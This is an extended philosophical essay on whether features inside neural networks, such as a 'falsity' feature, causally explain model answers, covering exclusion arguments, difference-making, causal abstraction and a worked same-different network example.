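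Another of his objections is that a belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself. Someone who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Dretske's rat learns a link from one state to one movement, which seems a poor model for this. A falsity feature likewise should lead to opposite answers to "Is this true?" and "Is this false?" Networks seem better suited to this than the rat, because training adjusts all the weights together, including those that combine the falsity feature with features of the question. Researchers can check whether training has produced the right combinations.

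Ludwig also points out that the exclusion argument applies again to structuring causes, because neurophysiology can supply these as well as triggering causes. Likewise, a network's initial weights, training examples and updates are together sufficient for its final weights, and all of them can be described without mentioning truth. A defender of the historical form has to show where in that process tracking makes a difference.

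Ludwig thinks that if we became convinced that somebody had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain her behaviour by her reasons, although she has no learning history. Similarly, a machine that drew weights at random could in principle produce an exact duplicate of a trained model. The duplicate would have no structuring cause that involved falsity, yet every experiment on its activations would give the same results as on the original. Anyone who thinks that the same explanation fits both models needs an explanation that doesn't depend on history.

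### A common causal factor

The present-tense form is stated most clearly in a debate about what speakers know of their own language. Gareth Evans imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned what each sentence means separately, while another might have a single disposition for each name and each predicate, and combine them. Both understand all hundred sentences, but if the second speaker forgets what one name means, she loses ten sentences at once, whereas the first can lose them one at a time. The pattern of loss is therefore evidence about their internal organisation, which we could not learn from their correct answers alone.

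In 1990 Martin Davies used the same idea to define tacit knowledge of a rule. A system with tacit knowledge must do more than behave as the rule describes, but it doesn't need to contain an explicit copy of the rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out Davies's three conditions and applies them to language models. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, when several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism, a "causal common factor", must mediate all of them. Third, the inputs must share some physical property that engages this mechanism. Davies calls this property syntactic structure.

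Her toy network completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If it has memorised the prompts, it processes each one along a separate path. If it has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a single component handles every prompt about the tower, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". Interventions can distinguish the two cases even when the networks give identical answers. Changing the shared component should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas changing one memorised path should affect just one answer.

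Davies himself thought that networks with distributed representations failed the third condition. The pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no property common to all inputs about coffee that could engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that language models need only satisfy a weaker condition. Their first layer turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and inputs with similar meanings must get embeddings that lie close together.

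This seems reasonable for the Eiffel Tower, since the prompts name the same object. It is less helpful with falsity, because "Paris is in Italy" and "Seven is an even number" need not be close at the input. If a common factor for falsity exists, the network has to compute it in some later layer. This would be possible if features are directions, since two patterns can differ in nearly every activation and still have the same value along one direction, and that value is a physical property they share.

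Budding's evidence that real models meet the second condition comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a model's activations until it lost the correct answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They then edited the weights of one such module to give the model a new fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edits largely carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

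We would expect the spread to paraphrases if the answers had a common factor, but some edits failed to spread or affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing had located the fact, so the tracing may not find the component that matters most. A successful edit shows that a module can control all these answers once researchers have written a new fact into it, but it is weaker evidence that the module controlled them before. In her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding adds criteria for such interventions based on Woodward's theory of causation, but still describes the evidence as preliminary.

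Finding a clear common factor would not settle how to label it, since neither Davies nor Budding requires the factor to have a meaning. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and all the cats have pointy ears and slit pupils while all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils. A component that mediates all the "cat" answers is then common to both the ear pattern and the pupil pattern. Budding suggests testing such a network on a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils. If no such animal appeared in training, the network's history probably gives no reason to label the component as tracking ear shape rather than pupil shape, or the reverse.

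### The arithmetic of recruitment

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on some examples, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Take one feature with activation *a*, and let *v* be the single weight that connects it to the answer "no". The score for "no" is

*z = va + b*,

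where *b* stands for all other contributions. A fixed function turns this score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Let *y* be 1 if the correct answer is "no" and 0 if it is "yes". The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), and its derivative with respect to *z* works out as *p* − *y*. This is the error signal, *δ*. Since raising *v* by a small amount raises *z* by *a* times that amount, the derivative with respect to *v* is *δa*. For *n* examples, the gradient is the average

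(1/*n*) Σ *δᵢaᵢ*,

and the program subtracts a small multiple of it from *v*.

Suppose the model sees two false and two true statements and initially gives "no" a probability of 0.5 for each. The error signal is −0.5 for the false statements and +0.5 for the true ones. If *a* is 1 for the false statements and 0 for the true ones, the average is (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.25, so *v* increases. If *a* is 1 for one false and one true statement, the two terms cancel and *v* does not change. The rat's case is much the same, since only the brain state that indicated the light came to control the lever.

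This partly answers the exclusion worry about training. The record of training contains each product *δᵢaᵢ*, but the products add up instead of cancelling because the feature was active for the false statements and inactive for the true ones. If the feature had not tracked falsity in those examples, the connection would not have grown as it did. So the historical form cites something that made a difference to the wiring.

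However, this explanation doesn't quite vindicate Dretske's notion of indication, because the gradient depends only on the activations and errors for the training examples. A feature that correlated with falsity in those examples by luck would get the same update as one with a lawful connection to it. Strictly speaking, the network is wired this way because the feature was active when the right answer was "no" during training.

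### Properties that coincide in training

Let *P* be the property of being false and *Q* the property of seldom appearing in print, and suppose that every training statement has both properties or neither. One researcher describes the feature as tracking *P* and another as tracking *Q*. Write *Pᵢ* = 1 if statement *i* has *P* and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for *Qᵢ*. If the activation equals 1 whenever the property is present and 0 otherwise, then

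(1/*n*) Σ *δᵢPᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ *δᵢQᵢ*,

because *Pᵢ* = *Qᵢ* for every example. The update to *v* is the same whichever property the feature "really" tracks. The updates to the weights below the feature are also the same, since they depend on the inputs, activations, weights and errors, and describing the feature differently changes none of these. Further training on the same kind of examples doesn't help either.

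Training of this kind cannot support the claim that the network has this wiring because the feature tracks *P* rather than *Q*. It supports only the claim that the feature came to affect the output because its values correlated with the correct answers, and they would have done so whether we describe the feature as tracking *P* or *Q*.

Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes it as the question of how a state could mean *dog*, and not *dog or blow to the head*, if dogs and blows to the head both cause it. Lockery and Stich similarly call indication "promiscuous", because a wide tree ring from a dry region indicates heavy rain as well as vigorous growth.

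The finished network may still respond to only one of the two properties, rarity or falsity. It could contain a feature for each, with equal values on all the training statements but different values on a common falsehood. The features' output weights get equal updates as long as their values stay equal, but the weights below them can change differently because rarity may be easier than falsity to compute from the text. The starting weights, the architecture and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) may then favour one of the features. If the network ends up with the rarity feature, the reason is that rarity was easier to learn, since tracking it produced no better answers in training than tracking falsity would have.

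Budding describes a real image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. Every picture of a horse in the training and test sets had the watermark, so the classifier's good results concealed the problem. To explain the classifier's answers, we need the property it responds to now, which is the watermark. Whoever labelled the pictures would presumably have written "horse" with or without the mark, so horses explain the labels, and one could argue that they therefore explain the wiring too. But that would make the watermark detector a horse detector that goes wrong whenever someone puts the mark on a picture of a car, and it would give us no reason to expect that the classifier may fail on an unmarked horse.

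In a large training set, two properties rarely coincide perfectly. Suppose a feature that tracks *P* and one that tracks *Q* differ on a fraction *ε* of the examples. If their values lie between 0 and 1 and the errors are the same for both, the gradients for their output weights differ by at most *ε*, because the error signal is never larger than 1. This difference may be negligible early in training but important later, when the errors on most examples have shrunk.

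For instance, suppose a rarity feature is active on a set of examples of which one in a thousand is true and the rest are false. If the error signal has shrunk to −0.001 on the falsehoods but is +0.9 on the truths, the truths contribute about +0.0009 to the average gradient and the falsehoods about −0.001. A few exceptions can therefore nearly cancel the contribution of all the other examples, and long training may separate properties that the early updates did not.

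To show that a feature got its role because it tracks *P*, researchers therefore need to know that the training data contained such exceptions and that these affected the weights. They can retrain a small network on data in which *P* and *Q* do not coincide. With a large language model, they can usually only test the finished model on common falsehoods and unusual truths. These tests can show what a shared mechanism responds to now, but the claim about how the feature got its role remains an inference.

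For any particular network, the question is whether inputs with the property produce their outputs through one shared mechanism, and whether that mechanism arose in training because its feature correlated with the property and not merely with a proxy.

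## Difference-making and the views that deny content a causal role

Theories of difference-making add to the program condition a requirement about what happens when the property is absent. Their defenders agree with Jackson and Pettit that high-level properties can explain effects, but they also count such properties as causes. On other views, what a state represents plays no causal role in a computation, or the explanation of a network's output isn't causal.

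### Interventions

On Woodward's interventionist account, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* quotes Woodward's four conditions for what counts as an intervention. If *X* is a feature's value and *Y* is the model's answer, the intervention must change the value and stop it from depending on whatever normally sets it, such as the sentence. The intervention may affect the answer only through the feature, and it must be statistically independent of the answer's other causes.

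Changing the input sentence doesn't meet these conditions, because the sentence can affect the answer through many paths that don't involve the feature. Overwriting the feature's value inside the network comes closer to meeting them.

The dispute about attention illustrates why difference-making matters. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes when a network processes a text, and researchers used to take a high weight as evidence that a word mattered to the output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble the weights without affecting performance, and Serrano and Smith found that they could sometimes set more than 90% of them to zero with the same result. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, conclude that nobody can manipulate these weights surgically enough to support causal explanations, so only non-causal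 ones remain. This seems too strong, because if an output stays the same when most weights are removed, we have learned that those weights made no difference to it, which is a causal fact. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks were so easy that the network didn't need attention.

Franklin-Hall (2016) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's account also allows *X* to be a cause of *Y* even if only one sort of intervention on *X* changes *Y*, and only against one background. So if steering a feature changes the model's answer on a single prompt, the feature counts as a cause of that answer, but this doesn't show that the feature explains the model's answers in general.

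### Causes of the right size

Stephen Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. In his example, a pigeon that pecks at all and only red objects pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was enough for the peck, but citing that as the cause suggests, wrongly, that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into two conditions. A property *F* makes a difference to *G* if and only if, in all relevantly similar situations,

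- *G* is present if *F* is present (the presence condition), and
- *G* is absent if *F* is absent (the absence condition).

They illustrate the conditions with a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more. If a patient recovers after taking 150 mg, the difference-maker is a dose of at least 150 mg. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, because 200 mg would also have worked. "More than 50 mg" fails the presence condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. Similarly, if a model answers "no" whenever a feature's value is above 1.5, and the value is 2.31 on some occasion, the difference-maker is a value above 1.5.

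The presence condition resembles programming, and difference-making adds the absence condition. The table shows how one condition can hold without the other for a model that answers four statements correctly.

| Statement | False | False and about a capital | False or about a capital | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Italy | present | present | present | "no" |
| Seven is an even number | present | absent | present | "no" |
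| Paris is in France | absent | absent | present | "yes" |
| Seven is an odd number | absent | absent | absent | "yes" |

The property of being false and about a capital programs for "no", since the answer is "no" whenever a sentence has this property. But it doesn't make a difference to the answer, because the model also outputs "no" for "Seven is an even number", which is false but not about a capital. The property of being false or about a capital is too general, because it includes "Paris is in France", for which the answer isn't "no". Of the three properties, only being false both programs for the answer and makes a difference to it.

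The result depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If we compare "Paris is in Italy" only with "Paris is in France", the property of being false and about a capital meets both conditions, because the comparison includes no other false statement that could rule it out. An interchange intervention that uses a single matched pair has the same limitation.

### Exclusion in the other direction

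Kim's argument gives the lower level priority, but List and Menzies argue that difference-making often reverses this. They discuss an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. A computer program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy against 12.5% for guessing. Many different firing sequences have the same average rate. If the actual sequence had not occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the same target. The intention, rather than the exact firing sequence, therefore makes the difference to the reach.

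Likewise, without its exact activations for "Paris is in Italy", the model might have had slightly different ones and still answered "no". In that case, the exact pattern fails the absence condition, but the model's registering the statement as false may meet it.

The exact pattern of activations would make a difference if small changes to it turned the answer into "yes" while the feature stayed high. List and Menzies call the higher-level relation realisation-sensitive in such cases, and they show that both levels can then be difference-makers. In other cases, only the lower level is a difference-maker. A pigeon that pecks only at crimson things doesn't peck because they are red, and a model that says "no" only to falsehoods about geography doesn't say it because they are false. Since this depends on the system, List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle, read as a claim about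 difference-makers, is true of some systems and false of others.

Kim would reply that causing an effect means producing it, which requires more than dependence. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production well enough, and that reading it as robust sufficiency gives the wrong results. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference to whether he does. In a network, production has a fairly clear meaning, because each layer's numbers are used to calculate the next layer's, but a full list of activations doesn't show which of them mattered to the network's answer.

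### The choice of variables

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality doesn't favour high-level explanations unless we restrict which variables an explanation may use. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have crashed at any speed over 30. One explanation uses a variable with the values "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph", and another uses the values "50 mph" and "20 mph". Changing either variable from its first value to its second prevents the crash. The narrow variable fits the effect as well as the broad one because it leaves out the other speeds over 30, which would have shown that "50 mph" is too specific.

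Franklin-Hall argues that requiring the variable to cover every possibility favours explanations so general that they are almost empty. For a network, the most general variable would be whether the activations cause the later layers to produce "no". This variable satisfies the presence and absence conditions perfectly but explains nothing. She argues that a compromise between generality and stability also fails, and that every causal theory of explanation needs some substantive restriction on variables.

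The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a restriction of this kind proposed by Michael Strevens. He starts with all the physical influences on an event and removes or weakens every detail that the event's occurrence doesn't depend on. Because both rocks and sonic booms shatter windows, this procedure could end with the unhelpful cause "a rock or a sonic boom". Strevens prevents this by requiring a cause's realisers to be close to one another in their underlying physics. For networks, the corresponding requirement would be that the activation patterns lead to the answer through the same mechanism. This would exclude the property of being one of 1,000 falsehoods that a model had memorised separately, although that property could satisfy both of List and Menzies's conditions.

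### Changing a property along with its realiser

To test whether registering falsity causes a network to answer "no", an interventionist should change whether the network registers falsity without affecting the answer by any other route. But nobody can do this without changing the activations that realise the registering, and the answer depends on those activations. If the test requires holding them fixed, nobody can carry it out. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a debate over whether interventionists are entitled to reject the exclusion principle.

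One reply is that we should hold a variable fixed only if it could have varied independently. Franklin-Hall calls such variables distinct. A wet road and an angry driver are distinct, since each can occur without the other, but travelling at 50 mph and travelling at over 30 mph are not, because no car can do the first without the second. It would be absurd to deny that speeding caused a crash just because we can't slow a car below 30 mph while keeping it at 50.

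The reply is good, but it leaves a practical problem because a property can be absent in several ways. The earlier activations (2, −1, 0.5) have a value of 1.6 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). We can bring this value to zero by subtracting 1.6 times the direction, which leaves (1.04, −1, −0.78), or by lowering only the first activation to about −0.67. Suppose the model answers "no" when the sum of the first and third activations is positive and "yes" otherwise. The sum is 0.26 after the subtraction, so the answer is still "no", but it is about −0.17 after the other change, so the answer becomes "yes". Setting the feature to zero therefore has no single effect on this network's answer. It would have one if nearly all the ways of bringing the feature to zero that ordinary inputs could produce led to the same answer, which is the program condition applied to the feature's absence.

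### Whether content is a cause

Many philosophers worry that what a state inside a network represents can't be a cause, because computers respond only to the form of their symbols. Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, gives an interventionist argument against this and rejects the idea that digital computation manipulates symbols by form alone. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, defends the same approach for psychology. In his view, psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed the relevant psychological states. For instance, a theory of vision might predict which shapes would look hollow if a person assumed that light came from below.

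Applied to the model, the argument is that if the state had represented the statement as true, the answer would have been "yes". But changing the content in this way also changes the activations. We can't dismiss this objection as we did for the car's speed, because content can vary while the activations stay fixed. On the distant planet where "Paris" names another city, the duplicate model's state is about that city, and the model still answers "no".

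A defender of content's causal role could reply that the answer does change if we describe it by its meaning, since the duplicate denies something about a different city. This reply is reasonable when we want to explain an assertion, but it helps less with most interpretability experiments, where researchers measure the probability of a word.

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept that computation is insensitive to content but deny that this makes content causally irrelevant. Their argument relies on the possibility of one physical state realising several formal descriptions. For example, an electrical gate might output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. This gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if high voltage stands for 0, because the output is then 1 whenever at least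 one input is 1. Content might help to settle which of these the gate computes, but both descriptions predict the same voltages, so this doesn't yet show that content influences the output voltage.

Frances Egan thinks computational explanations don't need content to have a causal influence. On her view, the explanation itself specifies which mathematical function a system computes and how. Talk of what the system's states represent in the world is a gloss that connects the computation to the ability people want to understand. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan uses the example of an adder, whose states carry information because a mapping assigns contents to them. One reason to favour this view is that a device could compute the same function, and operate in the same way, in surroundings where people would naturally interpret its states differently.

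For networks, Egan's view implies that a feature's value can explain an answer, while "falsity" only helps people follow the explanation. But without the word "false", or the name of some proxy property, researchers can't predict which statements will give the feature a high value. Egan could agree that the gloss is useful for prediction and still deny that a generalisation over false statements is part of the explanation. It seems to be part of the explanation if the question is why the model answers such different statements alike.

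Another argument for Egan's side comes from the training data. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, notes that the best theories of representation require causal links to the world, whereas networks learn mostly from texts and photos that people made. A network's states might therefore represent how people represent the world. A feature that seems to represent falsity might then represent what writers tend to deny, and distinguishing the two would require tests on common misconceptions.

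### Explanations without causes

Buijsman argues that even a feature's value isn't strictly a cause, because machine-learning systems are mathematical objects and a mathematical function has no causes inside it. Training fits a function to data, and researchers who explain the system's outputs want to understand that function. The system is also software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract specification distinct from any machine that runs it. Causal processes take place in the machine's chips.

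This leaves most of the interventionist's method intact. Buijsman holds that outputs still depend on inputs and internal parameters, and that the learned function depends on the training data. When developers added more dark-skinned faces to the training data for facial recognition systems, for instance, the accuracy gap between skin tones shrank. He also argues that Woodward's conditions on interventions can mostly be kept without the word "cause". It is harder to say what would have followed if a mathematical truth had been false, since 2 + 2 couldn't have been 5. Buijsman borrows a theory that allows impossible situations, but for a network, running the program on another input is usually enough.

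Geiger and colleagues instead treat computational explanations as causal, using the theory of causal abstraction. The two approaches differ most clearly when hardware fails. Suppose a memory fault changes a weight and the computer prints "yes" to "Paris is in Italy". The mathematical model still gives "no", so only the physical history of that machine explains the "yes". Interpretability researchers alter activations in running programs and record the outputs, so it is reasonable to call their findings causal as long as the hardware works as specified.

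Topological explanations are also meant to be non-causal. They cite a system's pattern of connections, or features of shape that survive stretching and bending. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, adopts a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. On this schema, a topological property explains an empirical one if both are present, the empirical property would have been different had the topological one been different, and citing the topological property answers the why-question someone asked.

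Rabiza's simplest case comes from Chris Olah. A network has to separate class A, the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, from class B, the numbers from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with one hidden unit that uses a smooth, steadily rising function can't do this, because the unit's output either rises or falls steadily along the line. The values for A therefore always lie between the values for the two halves of B, and no single threshold separates them. More one-unit layers don't help, because each layer keeps the numbers in order or reverses them. Two hidden units in the same layer are enough. If one switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, subtracting the second output from the first gives about 1 for A and about 0 for both parts of B.

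This explains the failure for every possible setting of the weights, which no account of one trained network's activations could do. Rabiza also argues that large networks may be too interconnected for researchers to take apart, in which case global properties would be more useful. However, he grants that topology and causal structure coincide in this simple network. Adding a hidden unit also looks like an ordinary intervention, and a network with two units would succeed only if training found suitable weights. The strongest topological explanations are therefore about what a network can't do, and they seldom compete with a claim about why it gave a particular answer.

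### One experiment under the different views

Suppose a model answers "no" to 100 false statements, and when researchers lower a feature to its typical value for true statements, 90 of the answers change to "yes". They also raise the feature on 100 true statements, and 85 answers change from "yes" to "no". They report that registering falsity caused the model's answers.

Woodward's account supports the claim that the feature's value is a cause, provided that the edits didn't work by some other route. It predicts that equally large edits in unrelated directions will usually have less effect. List and Menzies's conditions add that the answers should stay the same under changes that leave the feature high, and they rule out the word "falsity" if the effect is limited to one subject. For the 10 statements where the answer remained "no" after the feature was lowered, they also rule out saying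 that the feature's high value made the difference, at least if lowering it was a fair test of its absence. The program condition doesn't rule this out, since another cause of "no" could have taken over.

On Rescorla's position, the researchers could say that the model answered "no" because its state represented the statement as false. On Egan's, they could say this as a gloss, but they could not treat the content as a further cause, and an exact duplicate with different contents would give the same results in every experiment. Buijsman would accept all the figures but replace "caused" with "the answer depends on". A topological account yields no predictions about these edits unless the network's structure makes some answers impossible. If a network had only one hidden unit of the kind Olah describes, such an account would rule out any report that a high value of this unit marked exactly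 the numbers in class A.

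## Sameness of two pairs in a small network

In 1983 the psychologist David Premack introduced a task that tests whether an animal or a child can compare relations. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to indicate whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds beside two smiling faces, because the objects in each pair match. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square beside a smiling and a frowning face, because the objects in each pair differ. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no". Humans and chimpanzees succeed, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers argued that neural networks could never learn such tasks in a way that carries over to new objects, but later networks did.

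Sameness is a convenient property to start with because it depends only on the input and a network for the task can be small enough to check completely.

### The circuit and the hand-built network

Geiger and colleagues describe one algorithm for the task as a circuit with three gates. Each gate takes two binary values and outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The first gate compares the items in the left pair, the second compares those in the right pair, and the third compares the outputs of the first two.

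They also give the weights of a small network that does the same job. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output unit, and every unit applies ReLU to its sum. The first hidden layer computes

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), *h₂* = ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*), *h₃* = ReLU(*x₃* − *x₄*), *h₄* = ReLU(*x₄* − *x₃*).

At most one of *h₁* and *h₂* can be above zero, so their sum, *p*, is the size of the difference between the left pair's items. Likewise, *q* = *h₃* + *h₄* is the size of the difference in the right pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit gives weight 1 to each of the two ReLU terms and weight −0.99 to *p* and to *q*, so its value is

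*y* = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

A value of zero means "yes" and a positive value means "no".

In the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the two values in each pair differ. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 1). The output sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero, so the answer is "yes". In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the values in the right pair match. The hidden layers are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the answer is "no".

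Some text copies of the paper print the last two output weights as +0.99, but they must be −0.99. With the positive sign, the output for (1, 0, 0, 1) would be 1.98, giving the wrong answer, "no".

If the inputs are only 0 or 1, |*p* − *q*| would be enough and the negative weights could be zero, but those weights matter for other numbers. The pairs in (3, 1, 5, 4) differ by 2 and 1, so the output sum is 1 − 2.97 = −1.97, and the network correctly outputs "yes". For (1, 0, 0.5, 0.499), the sum is about 0.008, and the network wrongly outputs "no" although both pairs differ. It outputs "no" exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other.

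### Causal abstraction

The circuit has seven variables and the network has thirteen. Causal abstraction is a relation that makes it precise how the circuit can nevertheless describe the network. A simple model abstracts a detailed one if we can translate states and interventions from the detailed model into the simple one, and the simple model then correctly predicts the result of every intervention that has a translation. As a formula,

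τ(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under ω(*i*)).

Here *L* is the detailed model, *H* is the simple one, and *i* is an intervention on *L*. "Run" gives the state a model ends up in, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

When the hand-built network is translated into the circuit, the inputs stay the same. The left gate is 1 if *h₁* = *h₂*, and the right gate is 1 if *h₃* = *h₄*. The final gate is 1 if *y* is zero. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

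Interchange interventions test whether the formula holds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think some of its units carry the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but give those units the values they take for 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

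In the same way, we can run the same-different network on (1, 0, 0, 1), where both pairs differ, and replace *h₃* and *h₄* with their values for (0, 0, 1, 1), where the right pair matches. Both values are 0, so the first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The output is 0.01, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The circuit predicts this change, because its left gate is at 0 and we have set its right gate to 1. The network now gives the answer it would give if the right pair matched, although that pair still differs in the input.

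The 16 binary inputs give this intervention 256 combinations of an input to run and an input to copy from. The circuit correctly predicts the output for all of them, because the output depends only on *p*, which comes from one input, and *q*, which comes from the other. The same holds for the left pair.

If we allow inputs such as (1, 0, 0.5, 0.499), the circuit is only approximately right. A circuit whose final gate checks whether one difference is more than 199 times the other would fit the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues discuss choices of this sort and suggest that the simpler, less accurate circuit may still explain more. One reason is that the network's "no" counts as an error only when we compare the network with the simpler circuit.

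### Rotating the activation space

Geiger and colleagues report that researchers looked for the three-gate circuit in a network trained on the task but could not match the circuit's gates to sets of units. They found a match after they rotated the space of activations in a hidden layer.

A small example makes it clear why a rotation can help. Let *l* be 1 if the left pair matches and 0 otherwise, and let *r* be the same for the right pair. Suppose a layer has two units with the values

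*u* = (*r* + *l*)/√2 and *v* = (*r* − *l*)/√2.

The activations (*u*, *v*) are (0.71, −0.71) if only the left pair matches and (0.71, 0.71) if only the right pair matches. We want to change *r* from 0 to 1 in the first pattern while keeping *l* at 1, which requires the activations (1.41, 0). We can't do this by exchanging whole units, because copying *u* from the second pattern changes nothing and copying *v* changes *l* as well as *r*. But if we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, the two new coordinates are *l* and *r*. We can then replace *r* with its value from the second pattern, rotate back, and run the rest of the network from (1.41, 0).

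Researchers find such rotations with a method called distributed alignment search. They choose a layer and the number of coordinates for each gate. They then work out what the circuit would answer for many interchange interventions, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation to make the network give the same answers. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out interventions on which the network's answer matches the circuit's. The features this method finds are directions, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls "linear features".

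Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the search on a network with three layers of 16 units, which solved the task with over 99% accuracy. Each of the four items was a list of four numbers. Matching gates to whole units generally gave the lowest scores. Rotations did better, but their scores fell substantially in the third layer. One possible explanation is that the network has merged the two comparisons by that layer.

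### Mappings that do too much

A translation is an invertible recoding of a system's states, such as a rotation. Geiger and colleagues define a system as implementing an algorithm if, after some permitted translation, we can group its variables so that the algorithm is an abstraction of the system. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we permit.

They illustrate this with a second circuit. One of its middle gates checks whether the left pair matches. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. Nothing uses the left-pair gate's result. However, we can recode the two middle values by keeping the left pair's value and replacing the final answer with a value that is 1 if the two are equal. This new value is 1 exactly when the right pair matches, so the recoded circuit is the three-gate circuit.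 But interventions become strange under this recoding. To set "the left pair matches" to 1, we must also rewire the gate that computes the answer so that it depends only on the right pair.

Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result. Their theorem makes five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
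3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation pattern that leads to it.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, and with no restriction on the mapping, the network implements every algorithm that solves the same task.

The proof builds the algorithm's answers into the mapping. It numbers every input and recodes a layer so that each coordinate identifies the current input. With two coordinates, the recoded layer is (5, 5) for input 5 and (9, 9) for input 9. From either coordinate we can work out anything the algorithm would compute from that input, including whether the right pair matches. Copying one coordinate from input 9 into the run on input 5 gives (9, 5). No input produces this pattern, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We look up what the algorithm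 would answer after the corresponding intervention and choose activations that lead to that answer. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and there are enough of them to give every mixed pattern its own. The patterns that inputs do produce keep their original activations, so the network behaves normally when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption matters here because the hand-built network violates it. Its first hidden layer is the same for the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so it no longer contains the value of the first item. An algorithm might store a copy of the first item and compare it with the second item later. Replacing the stored copy with a 0 or with a 1 should then lead to different answers. But copying activations from (0, 0, 1, 1) and from (1, 1, 1, 1) must have the same effect, whatever the mapping, so the network's hidden layers don't implement this algorithm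 or any other that stores the first item's value.

Most networks discard less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption when their weights are still random. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in their same-different networks.

### What happened in the experiments

The theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found by training non-linear mappings, using an invertible neural network of up to ten layers. On the same-different task, they tested the three-gate circuit and an algorithm that computes only the left comparison as a separate step. For both, the non-linear mappings reached nearly perfect scores in all three layers. The earlier drop in the third layer, which had seemed to show where the network merges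 its comparisons, therefore depended on restricting the mappings to rotations.

Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first item, and its scores stayed at around 50% with every kind of mapping. Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that multi-layered invertible networks could not learn the required mappings, but only the results for the copying algorithm fit that conclusion. Sutter and colleagues attribute even that failure to a mapping network that was too small, since the first item did seem to be present in the activations.

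The most troubling results come from networks with random weights, which can't do the task. In these networks, the most complex mappings still scored over 80% on the three-gate circuit. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

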